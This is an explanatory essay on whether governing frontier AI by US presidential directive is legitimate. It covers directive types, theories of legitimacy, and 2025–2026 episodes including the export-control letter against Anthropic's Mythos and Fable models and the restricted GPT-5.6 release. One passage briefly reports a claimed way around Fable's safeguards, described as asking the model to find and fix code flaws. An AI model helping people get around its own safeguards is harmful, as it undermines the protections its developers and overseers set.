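# The democratic legitimacy of governing frontier AI by presidential directive

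## Presidential directives and what makes a decision legitimate

A presidential directive is a formal instruction from the president of the United States to the executive branch, the part of the federal government that carries out the laws. Since October 2023, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used directives as the main federal means of governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress has debated these models but has passed no general statute on them. Some people think this is a poor way for a democracy to govern a powerful technology, while others think an elected president is the right person to act when the legislature does not. They disagree partly about the law and partly about what makes any government decision deserve respect.

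### The kinds of directive

The best-known presidential directive is the executive order. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines it, but hardly anyone disputes that presidents may issue one. In *Executive Orders*, an introduction written for Congress, Richards (2021) traces the practice to George Washington, who asked the heads of departments for an account of their affairs. Later presidents used executive orders to intern Japanese Americans, desegregate the armed forces, and set up advisory committees. Most executive orders instruct officials on how to use powers they already have.

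A presidential memorandum works much like an executive order. In 2000 the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on law, concluded that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. The title does affect whether the directive is published. A statute requires the publication of executive orders in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with exceptions such as orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff. A memorandum appears there only if the president finds that it has general applicability and legal effect. Proclamations usually concern private persons, and a few statutes, including the immigration law, require that form. Even so, presidents do not always use the labels consistently. President Trump issued his first two restrictions on travel from certain countries as executive orders and the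 third as a proclamation, and the Supreme Court did not comment on the change when it ruled on the third.

National security memoranda set policy on defence, intelligence and related matters, and the public often cannot read them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), many stay classified for years or decades after the administration that issued them has left office. Each administration tends to rename them. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda.

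### Why a directive binds officials and not companies

Officials follow a directive because the president heads the branch they work in, but a company is outside that chain of command. A House committee wrote in 1957 that the president has no authority over private citizens except where the Constitution or a statute grants it, and that a proclamation without such a grant is "at best hortatory". A directive with the force of law must therefore rest on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, which presidents invoke mostly in military and foreign affairs, or on a power that Congress has delegated.

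The Defense Production Act is a delegation of this kind. It lets the president give priority to contracts needed for national defence and allocate materials. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, President Trump found that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria and delegated his powers over that part of the food supply to the Secretary of Agriculture. The order could apply to private meatpackers because Congress had already given the president authority over them.

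In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike. No statute authorised the order, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts still use the three categories from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and lowest when the act goes against the will of Congress. Jackson called the middle category a "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power and its silence may in practice encourage the president to act. The gap-filling argument, which holds that an elected president may legitimately act where Congress has not acted in time, fits this middle category best.

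At least one presidential order on AI has already aimed at more than its legal basis supports. In December 2025 President Trump instructed the Justice Department to assemble a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), the order gives the department no new legal powers, so to attack a state law in court, its lawyers must still find a federal statute or constitutional provision that the law violates. The Brennan Center opposes the order, but this is the standard view of the law. A directive can still affect companies, because the officials who receive it may change how they enforce existing laws, what they buy and whom they sue.

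### Statute, agency rule and directive

The same policy, say a requirement to test AI models before release, could in principle take any of three legal forms.

| Form | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | No fixed time; most bills never pass | Congress, by a new statute; courts, if it violates the Constitution |
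| Agency rule | An agency, within powers that Congress gave it | About 13 months at the median from proposal to final rule | The agency, usually by the same procedure; Congress; courts |
| Directive | The president | As long as the White House needs to draft it | Any later president, or the same one; Congress, if the directive rests on delegated power; courts |

An agency normally makes a rule through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the important ones before the rule becomes binding. This procedure is set by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Agencies make rules routinely, publishing over 2,000 final regulations a year on average, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

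The evidence on whether rulemaking is slow is mixed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the common complaint that it is, and puts the median time from first notice to final publication at 401 days. It counted 167 rules, or 46 per cent, that took less than a year, and six that took more than ten years. These figures exclude drafting before the notice, however, and rules on some subjects take much longer. The Environmental Protection Agency's air office typically needs two and a half years for a significant rule.

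A directive skips the public stage. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, the Office of Management and Budget circulates a draft among interested agencies, commonly for three rounds of comment. The Office of Legal Counsel then reviews the text, and the president signs it. Some presidents have departed from this procedure, and doing so has no legal consequence.

Presidential directives are quick to issue but may not last. A directive stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but any successor can cancel it with another. In 1992 the first President Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that nobody could make them join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, the second President Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Obama revoked that in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced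 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Congress can stop such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions orders against Russia.

### Legality, justification and acceptance

A court that upholds a directive has settled only whether it is lawful. In *Author's Response*, a reply to commentators on a book about the Supreme Court, Fallon (2020) distinguishes three senses of legitimacy that people often confuse in ordinary speech. Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria. A decision has moral legitimacy if it can change people's moral rights and duties, so that even those who think it mistaken owe it respect. It has sociological legitimacy if people believe it deserves respect, whether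 or not they are right. Plainer names for the three are legality, justification and acceptance.

A decision or a government can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, which rested on an executive order by President Roosevelt, but few people would now call the exclusion justified. Fallon's example of acceptance without justification is the Nazi regime in 1930s Germany. Protecting one kind of legitimacy can also weaken another. Grove argues in *The Supreme Court’s Legitimacy Dilemma* that justices under political attack may feel pressure to give up some of the legal legitimacy of their rulings to protect the Court's public reputation.

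Philosophers disagree about what justification requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts John Rawls, who sought to justify coercive power, with Joseph Raz, who sought to justify authority. On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A well-informed order on testing AI models might pass that test even though nobody voted on it, so many readers will want more than Raz's test. Fallon also wants more, and names democracy, just results and fair procedure as separate sources of moral legitimacy. None of these writers equates legitimacy with being right, so a president's order on AI can be legitimate even if it is a mistake, and a wise order can be illegitimate.

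The political theorist David Beetham tried to bring justification and acceptance closer together by arguing that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. Good performance alone does not meet this standard. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws this lesson from social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise but still faced a crisis of trust because people questioned what right a handful of firms had to make the rules. Abiri is writing about the power of AI systems and their makers, not about presidents, and the evidence is a historical analogy, but it still poses a problem for anyone who wants to defend a directive by its results alone.

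### Input, throughput and output

Scholars of the European Union, where voters are far removed from many decisions, have divided legitimacy into more specific types. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from government that responds to what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve common problems. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output works well, whether those who run it are accountable, and whether outsiders can observe it and take part.

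An AI example of each:

- Input: the Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, and the party's candidate won the election.
- Throughput: outsiders can, or cannot, read the terms on which the government examines a model before release.
- Output: the examination does, or does not, catch a model that could shut down a power grid.

A president who acts alone usually offers an election and good results in place of an open process, so it matters a great deal how far one of these can make up for another. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) reports that scholars often let good results offset weak participation, or the reverse, but allow no such trade for throughput, the quality of the process. A corrupt or biased process casts doubt even on a good policy, but an excellent one cannot make up for a bad policy. Scharpf is stricter and denies that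 strength on one dimension can fully replace weakness on another. These are theorists' claims supported by European cases, not findings about American voters.

Scharpf also argues that safeguards against the abuse of power add vetoes, and that more vetoes leave a government less able to act. A statute has to pass many vetoes and a directive hardly any, which makes it easier for a government to act by directive but also easier to abuse its power. For Scharpf, how much justification a decision needs also depends on how heavily it burdens the people it affects. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). An order about vocabulary needs little justification compared with one that keeps a company from selling its main product.

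### Compared with what?

A decision loses legitimacy to the extent that it is harder to justify to the people it governs than if it had been made in another available way. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which alternative is used for comparison. A directive under which federal officials test new models before release seems hard to justify compared with a statute, since no representative had to vote on it and its opponents had no chance to amend it. The gap is narrower when the alternative is an agency rule, because unelected officials would write that too, but the public still loses the chance to comment and get an answer. The directive may be more legitimate than having no federal rule, because the decision that a model is safe enough would otherwise rest largely with the company that sells it, which voters did not choose.

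States have passed their own AI laws where there is no federal rule. By July 2025 the Brennan Center had counted more than 149 important laws on AI and its risks in at least 40 states, passed since 2019 by both Republican and Democratic legislatures. When a president uses a directive to push such laws aside, the president's claim to democratic legitimacy has to be weighed against that of the elected legislatures that passed them.

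Scharpf makes a respectable argument that voters cannot reasonably expect a treaty among many governments to match their own ideal, and can ask only that it serve them better than no agreement would. Defenders of presidential action on AI reason similarly when they point to Congress's inaction. But Scharpf applied this low standard to treaties that every national parliament had to ratify, whereas a directive requires no vote.

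A statute that cannot pass is not an "available" alternative, but the president helps determine whether it can pass by backing a bill or threatening a veto. Alternatives can also become available over time. In the first weeks after a dangerous model appears, the only alternative to a directive may be to do nothing, but a year later an agency rule may be possible. Executive Order 14110 was in force for 448 days, longer than the median rule in the Cato Institute's count took from notice to publication. An agency could have used that time, however, only where Congress had already given it the power to make such a rule. Two people may therefore disagree about a directive without either being mistaken if one judges it on the day it is signed and the other judges it two years later, when it is still in force.

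### The main directives on frontier AI, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110 (Biden), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 24 October 2024: national security memorandum on AI (Biden).
- 20 January 2025: Executive Order 14148 (Trump), rescinding Executive Order 14110 among others.
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179 (Trump), on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
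- 23 July 2025: executive order (Trump) against ideological bias in the AI models that the government uses, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists.
- 24 November 2025: executive order (Trump) on the Genesis Mission, an initiative to use AI in scientific research, as Collins (2025), in *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*, reported.
- 11 December 2025: executive order (Trump) against state AI laws.
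- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409 (Trump), on advanced AI innovation and security.
- 5 June 2026: National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (Trump), on AI for national security.
- 29 September 2026: executive order (Trump) on the term "Super Intelligence".

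## How a directive comes to bind AI developers

A directive on AI binds officials, not developers, so it affects companies only through how those officials use the powers they hold. They can use those powers in four ways.

| Route | What officials use | An AI case | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing statute | A power that Congress has already delegated | Reporting duties under Executive Order 14110; the June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Penalties set by the statute |
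| Federal purchasing | The government's choice of suppliers and contract terms | The 2026 ban on Anthropic's products | Sales to the government, and perhaps to its contractors |
| Negotiated promise | An agreement without legal force | The accord of 29 September 2026 | Bad publicity, and the goodwill of officials who have other powers |
| Request backed by a threat | The prospect that officials will turn to one of the other routes | The limited release of GPT-5.6 | Whatever the officials might do next |

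In practice the routes overlap. Officials can extract a promise by threatening to use a statute, and companies take a request more seriously when they have just watched a competitor refuse one.

### Reporting duties under the Defense Production Act

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden used an existing statute to require companies building the models that took the most computing power to report to the government. They had to explain how they developed and trained a model, who owned its weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) and what vulnerabilities it had. A company that filed its report could still release the model whenever it liked.

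Biden relied on the Defense Production Act's information-gathering provision rather than its better-known powers over contracts and materials. The provision lets the president demand reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and collect information for studies of how well American industry can support national defence.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that Biden went beyond the Defense Production Act. The president has discretion only in administering the Act, which is meant to secure the goods the country needs for national defence. Congress defined national defence to include military and energy production, stockpiling, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have mostly used the Act when something physical was scarce or urgently needed.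 Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump to get ventilators during the pandemic. AI models, by contrast, were not in short supply. Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a power of great economic or political importance into a statute unless Congress clearly granted it.

The argument works better against the order as a whole than against section 4.2. Mehra quotes Biden's concerns about fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content as evidence that the reports had little to do with defence, but those passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose. The reporting duties themselves dealt with the testing and security of a few very large models. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure also covers "cyber-based" systems, and its provision on industry studies does not mention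 shortages. Mehra also concedes that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, the problem with section 4.2 lay partly in the reasons Biden gave for it. Trump rescinded the order before any court decided the question.

The dispute matters for legitimacy as well as law. A president who uses a delegated power can say that Congress agreed to its use. That claim weakens as the use moves further from what Congress had in mind, and Congress first passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War.

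### Purchasing as a form of control

The federal government is a large customer, and it can attach conditions to what it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order on ideological bias applies only to models that agencies use, but a developer might not think it worth building a separate version for everyone else. This power has limits. Mehra describes *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order that President Clinton had based on the Procurement Act. The judges accepted that the Act gives the president broad discretion, but they required a clear "nexus" between an order and the Act's purposes, so the chance that an order might do some good was not enough.

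In early 2026 the Trump administration used federal purchasing against a single AI developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The ban comes close to regulation because Anthropic could lose private customers as well as government contracts.

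In late August, six months after the first of these measures, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. She called the record the government submitted to justify the measures "slim". NPR expected the government to fight the ruling.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

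In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump responded with an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers the release of new models. Trump gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two procedures, in consultation with other offices.

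The first procedure is a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what a model can do in cyberspace. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The second is the voluntary framework, which offers a developer three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be a covered one.
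- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start, so ordinary customers could wait longer than a month.

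The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so other dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, would not make a model a covered model. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the president gave up little by including it. Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes no particular one. The disclaimer also limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws and bars anyone from enforcing the order in court. If officials demanded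 a licence under some other statute, a developer could not use the disclaimer to stop them.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department did that, using export control law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It can do so through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or activity. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public comment that an agency rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before announcing a broader public restriction.

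Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

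The two sides disagree about why this happened. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a company both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

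Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes something much less alarming. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the government has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders judge who was right.

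If Sacks's account is accurate, officials first made a request and used the statute only after Anthropic refused. Every other developer could see what that refusal had led to.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal dispute is over whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. Commerce's authority to control exports is not in doubt. Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls his use of both provisions novel.

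One objection is that the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers and the user gets only text. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, and companies have relied on that advice ever since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

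Applying the order to foreigners inside the United States raises a separate problem. Under the "deemed export" rule, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and that the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can barely read. A Fable user sees even less than the object code. The military intelligence regulation also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreign person.

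Commerce can argue that access to a model can leak some of what its weights contain, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein, who finds the legal authority plausible, suggests another theory. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Commerce's position is strongest on the weights, but a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and none of its ordinary customers. Most of the order's effect came from restricting access to the models, where the legal case is weakest.

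Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### How the restriction ended

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to let its own foreign employees use the model again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

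On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

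The commitment on future models matters most. The June letter concerned two named products, but when it lapsed, the department had a promise about products that did not yet exist. Officials had used a power of doubtful scope to obtain a commitment that no one has shown the statute lets them demand. No court reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic had little bargaining power because its main product was offline.

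### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 of them and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI had shown the model to officials for about a month beforehand. It had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected such severe restrictions.

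OpenAI received no is-informed letter and faced no reported legal order. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 7 July. OpenAI set the public release for 9 July. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the talks led OpenAI to make many changes before the release.

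### The framework, the accord and the December deadlines

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting produced a finished framework. The White House did not publish it.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document with President Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the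 companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

Under the framework, the government examines a model before its release. The accord instead covers how companies monitor their own models, and nothing reported about it gives officials a say in whether a model is released. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

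A White House task force took charge of carrying out the accord. On 3 December it met the companies and announced deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and the companies are to announce a process for controls that would, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

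These commitments are more definite than those in the September document, and the public can check some of them, such as hiring an auditor. But Semafor still called the accord "nonbinding" in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the reports of the meeting mention no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Does this amount to licensing?

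Many observers think that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, said so in Fortune four days after the letter to Anthropic. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had turned out to be an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. The claim has support on both left and right, although some of the repetition comes from Conner, who made the case again in October for the legal site Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

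De facto licensing means that companies wait for government approval even though no law requires it. The Anthropic episode, the most cited example, fits this definition poorly, because Lutnick told Anthropic that the law did require a licence and threatened to punish the company if it went ahead without one. If he was right about the statute, this was ordinary legal licensing imposed on one company; otherwise, it was an unlawful order that the company obeyed.

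The GPT-5.6 launch fits much better. OpenAI had a finished product and no legal duty to hold it back. It limited the launch because officials asked, let them approve individual customers, and opened the model to the public after they agreed. According to The Information, Altman told staff that complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. He evidently thought refusing would delay the release longer than complying.

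The administration answers that participation is voluntary, and the order uses that word and disclaims any licensing requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Some of the history supports this view. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of its cooperation. Developers also sometimes hold back powerful models on their own initiative, as Anthropic did in April when it shared Mythos only with selected partners. A company that shows the government a model with dangerous hacking skills, and then waits two weeks, may simply be acting responsibly.

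Kessler's testimony to Congress makes the administration's answer harder to accept. S&P Global (2026) reported that Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew the bureau could use them if a developer skipped the procedure in the June order. The official in charge of export controls was thus presenting them as the consequence of staying out of a voluntary scheme, which goes further than simply having the power to impose them. After that, a developer would find it risky to treat participation as optional.

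The claim of de facto licensing is well supported for the period between 12 June and 9 July, at least for OpenAI. There is less evidence for the months since. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether developers now wait for permission or only give the government early access and then release on their own schedule. The accord is, if anything, evidence of lighter control.

"Licensing" may also be too generous a term for the arrangement, since a licensing system normally has published criteria, a named decision-maker and a deadline. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked which criteria would decide whether Fable came back, who in the administration would decide, and whether Commerce had measured other companies' models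 against the same standard. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the arrangement in late June as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reported.

A formal system would also give a company a decision to challenge, since an applicant whom an agency turns down can usually ask a court whether the agency followed the law. OpenAI chose to accept a request, so it is hard to see what a judge could have set aside.

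## The case for presidential action when Congress does not act

Someone could accept that officials ran an informal licensing system in the summer of 2026 and still think President Trump was right to let them. If no statute told OpenAI when it could release a model, Congress might be at fault for not passing one. The gap-filling argument generalizes this view into the claim that the president may act when Congress does not.

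### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. The whole nation elects the president, whereas each member of Congress answers to one state or district.
2. When a president signs an order, voters can see who made the decision and whom to blame for it.
3. Congress has had the chance to govern frontier AI by statute and has not taken it.
4. Delay does harm, because new models arrive faster than Congress legislates and some of the damage would be permanent.
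5. An order is easy to undo. Congress can replace it with a statute, and the next president can cancel it in a day.

A sensible defender therefore claims only that the president may act until Congress does. Under this argument, the president may not override a statute, and the justification lapses once Congress legislates. The case is stronger because the realistic alternative, for now, is that each company decides for itself when its model is safe to sell.

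### Kagan on accountability and energy

The best-known defence of presidential control, Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001), predates frontier AI by two decades. Kagan described how President Clinton, who faced a hostile Congress for most of his time in office, turned to the agencies instead. He sent their heads formal directives on how to use the powers Congress had given them, then announced the results as his own. Kagan, who had worked on some of these measures in the White House and now sits on the Supreme Court, called this system presidential administration and thought it made government more accountable and more effective.

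In her argument about accountability, she puts little weight on the last election. A president can win without a majority, or even with fewer votes than an opponent, and the result rarely shows what voters think about one policy, let alone the details of regulation. Claims of a mandate, she writes, often have a "tinny timbre". She relies more on what presidents do after taking office. They need national public support to win a second term or to get anything done, so they pay attention to what most people want. Others who shape agency policy have weaker reasons to do so. Permanent staff are not elected, interest groups represent their own members, and congressional committees are seldom representative of the country.

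Kagan follows Alexander Hamilton on effectiveness. In *Federalist* No. 70, a 1788 essay defending the new Constitution, Hamilton called for an executive with energy, meaning one that could decide and act quickly. "A feeble executive implies a feeble execution of the government," he wrote. Kagan thought the country needed more of this energy by the 1990s. Congress was often deadlocked because different parties controlled different branches and had moved further apart. Agencies had also slowed, partly because courts kept adding to the procedures for making a rule. A president can overcome both kinds of delay. Kagan accepts that a more active government will make more mistakes, but she prefers that to a government unable to respond.

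Kagan's theory, however, is too narrow to support the gap-filling argument. It lets the president direct how officials use discretion that a statute has already given them, but gives the president "no greater warrant than an agency official" to go beyond it. She expected presidents to press against those limits harder than agencies would, and she looked to the courts to restrain them. She gives no reason to think that the president may supply power where Congress has delegated none.

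### Old statutes and a blocked Congress

Congress has usually delegated some relevant authority already, even if it had another problem in mind. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) studied how agencies use old laws to address new problems. When they wrote, Congress had not passed a major environmental statute for nearly 25 years, so the Environmental Protection Agency was using the Clean Air Act to limit greenhouse gases. The federal energy regulator was managing modern electricity markets under a law from 1935. Freeman and Spence blame the lack of new statutes on the parties, which had become more uniform internally and moved further apart, making majorities harder to assemble. They think agencies are better placed than courts to bring old laws up to date. They also note that a weak Congress strengthens the president, since nobody is likely to overrule an agency that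 follows the president's lead.

AI looks like another such case, with the Defense Production Act and the 2018 export control law in place of the Clean Air Act. But Freeman and Spence defend the two agencies largely because both made policy through notice and comment, announced their plans well in advance, and scaled back those that might have failed in court or angered Congress. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went through no public process, so the agencies' record lends it little support.

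Legal scholars also disagree about whether it is democratic to reuse a law in this way. Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker see a democratic deficit because neither the legislators who passed the law nor the people they represented had the new use in mind. Pierce (2020) extends this concern to broad powers that Congress gave the president, citing President Trump's use of a 1962 trade law. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) replies that reinterpreting an old law can bring policy closer to the preferences of the people it now governs. This argument has some force for AI, since no legislator in 1950 had a view on language models. But it works only if the official who reinterprets the law knows and cares what people now want, so it depends on Kagan's claim about presidents.

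A bolder defence treats Congress's failure to act as a wrong that gives the president more freedom to act alone. In *Self-Help and the Separation of Powers*, Pozen (2014) takes the idea from international law, which lets a state answer another state's wrongful act with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. He applies it to President Obama, who used the slogan "We Can't Wait" for acting without Congress. In one of Pozen's examples, a bill to protect immigrants who had arrived as children passed the House and won 55 votes in the Senate, but a minority blocked it with a filibuster, which lets 41 senators stop most bills. Obama later halted deportations for about a million of these immigrants on his own authority. On a sympathetic reading, he was responding to a breach of the unwritten rules that let the branches work together.

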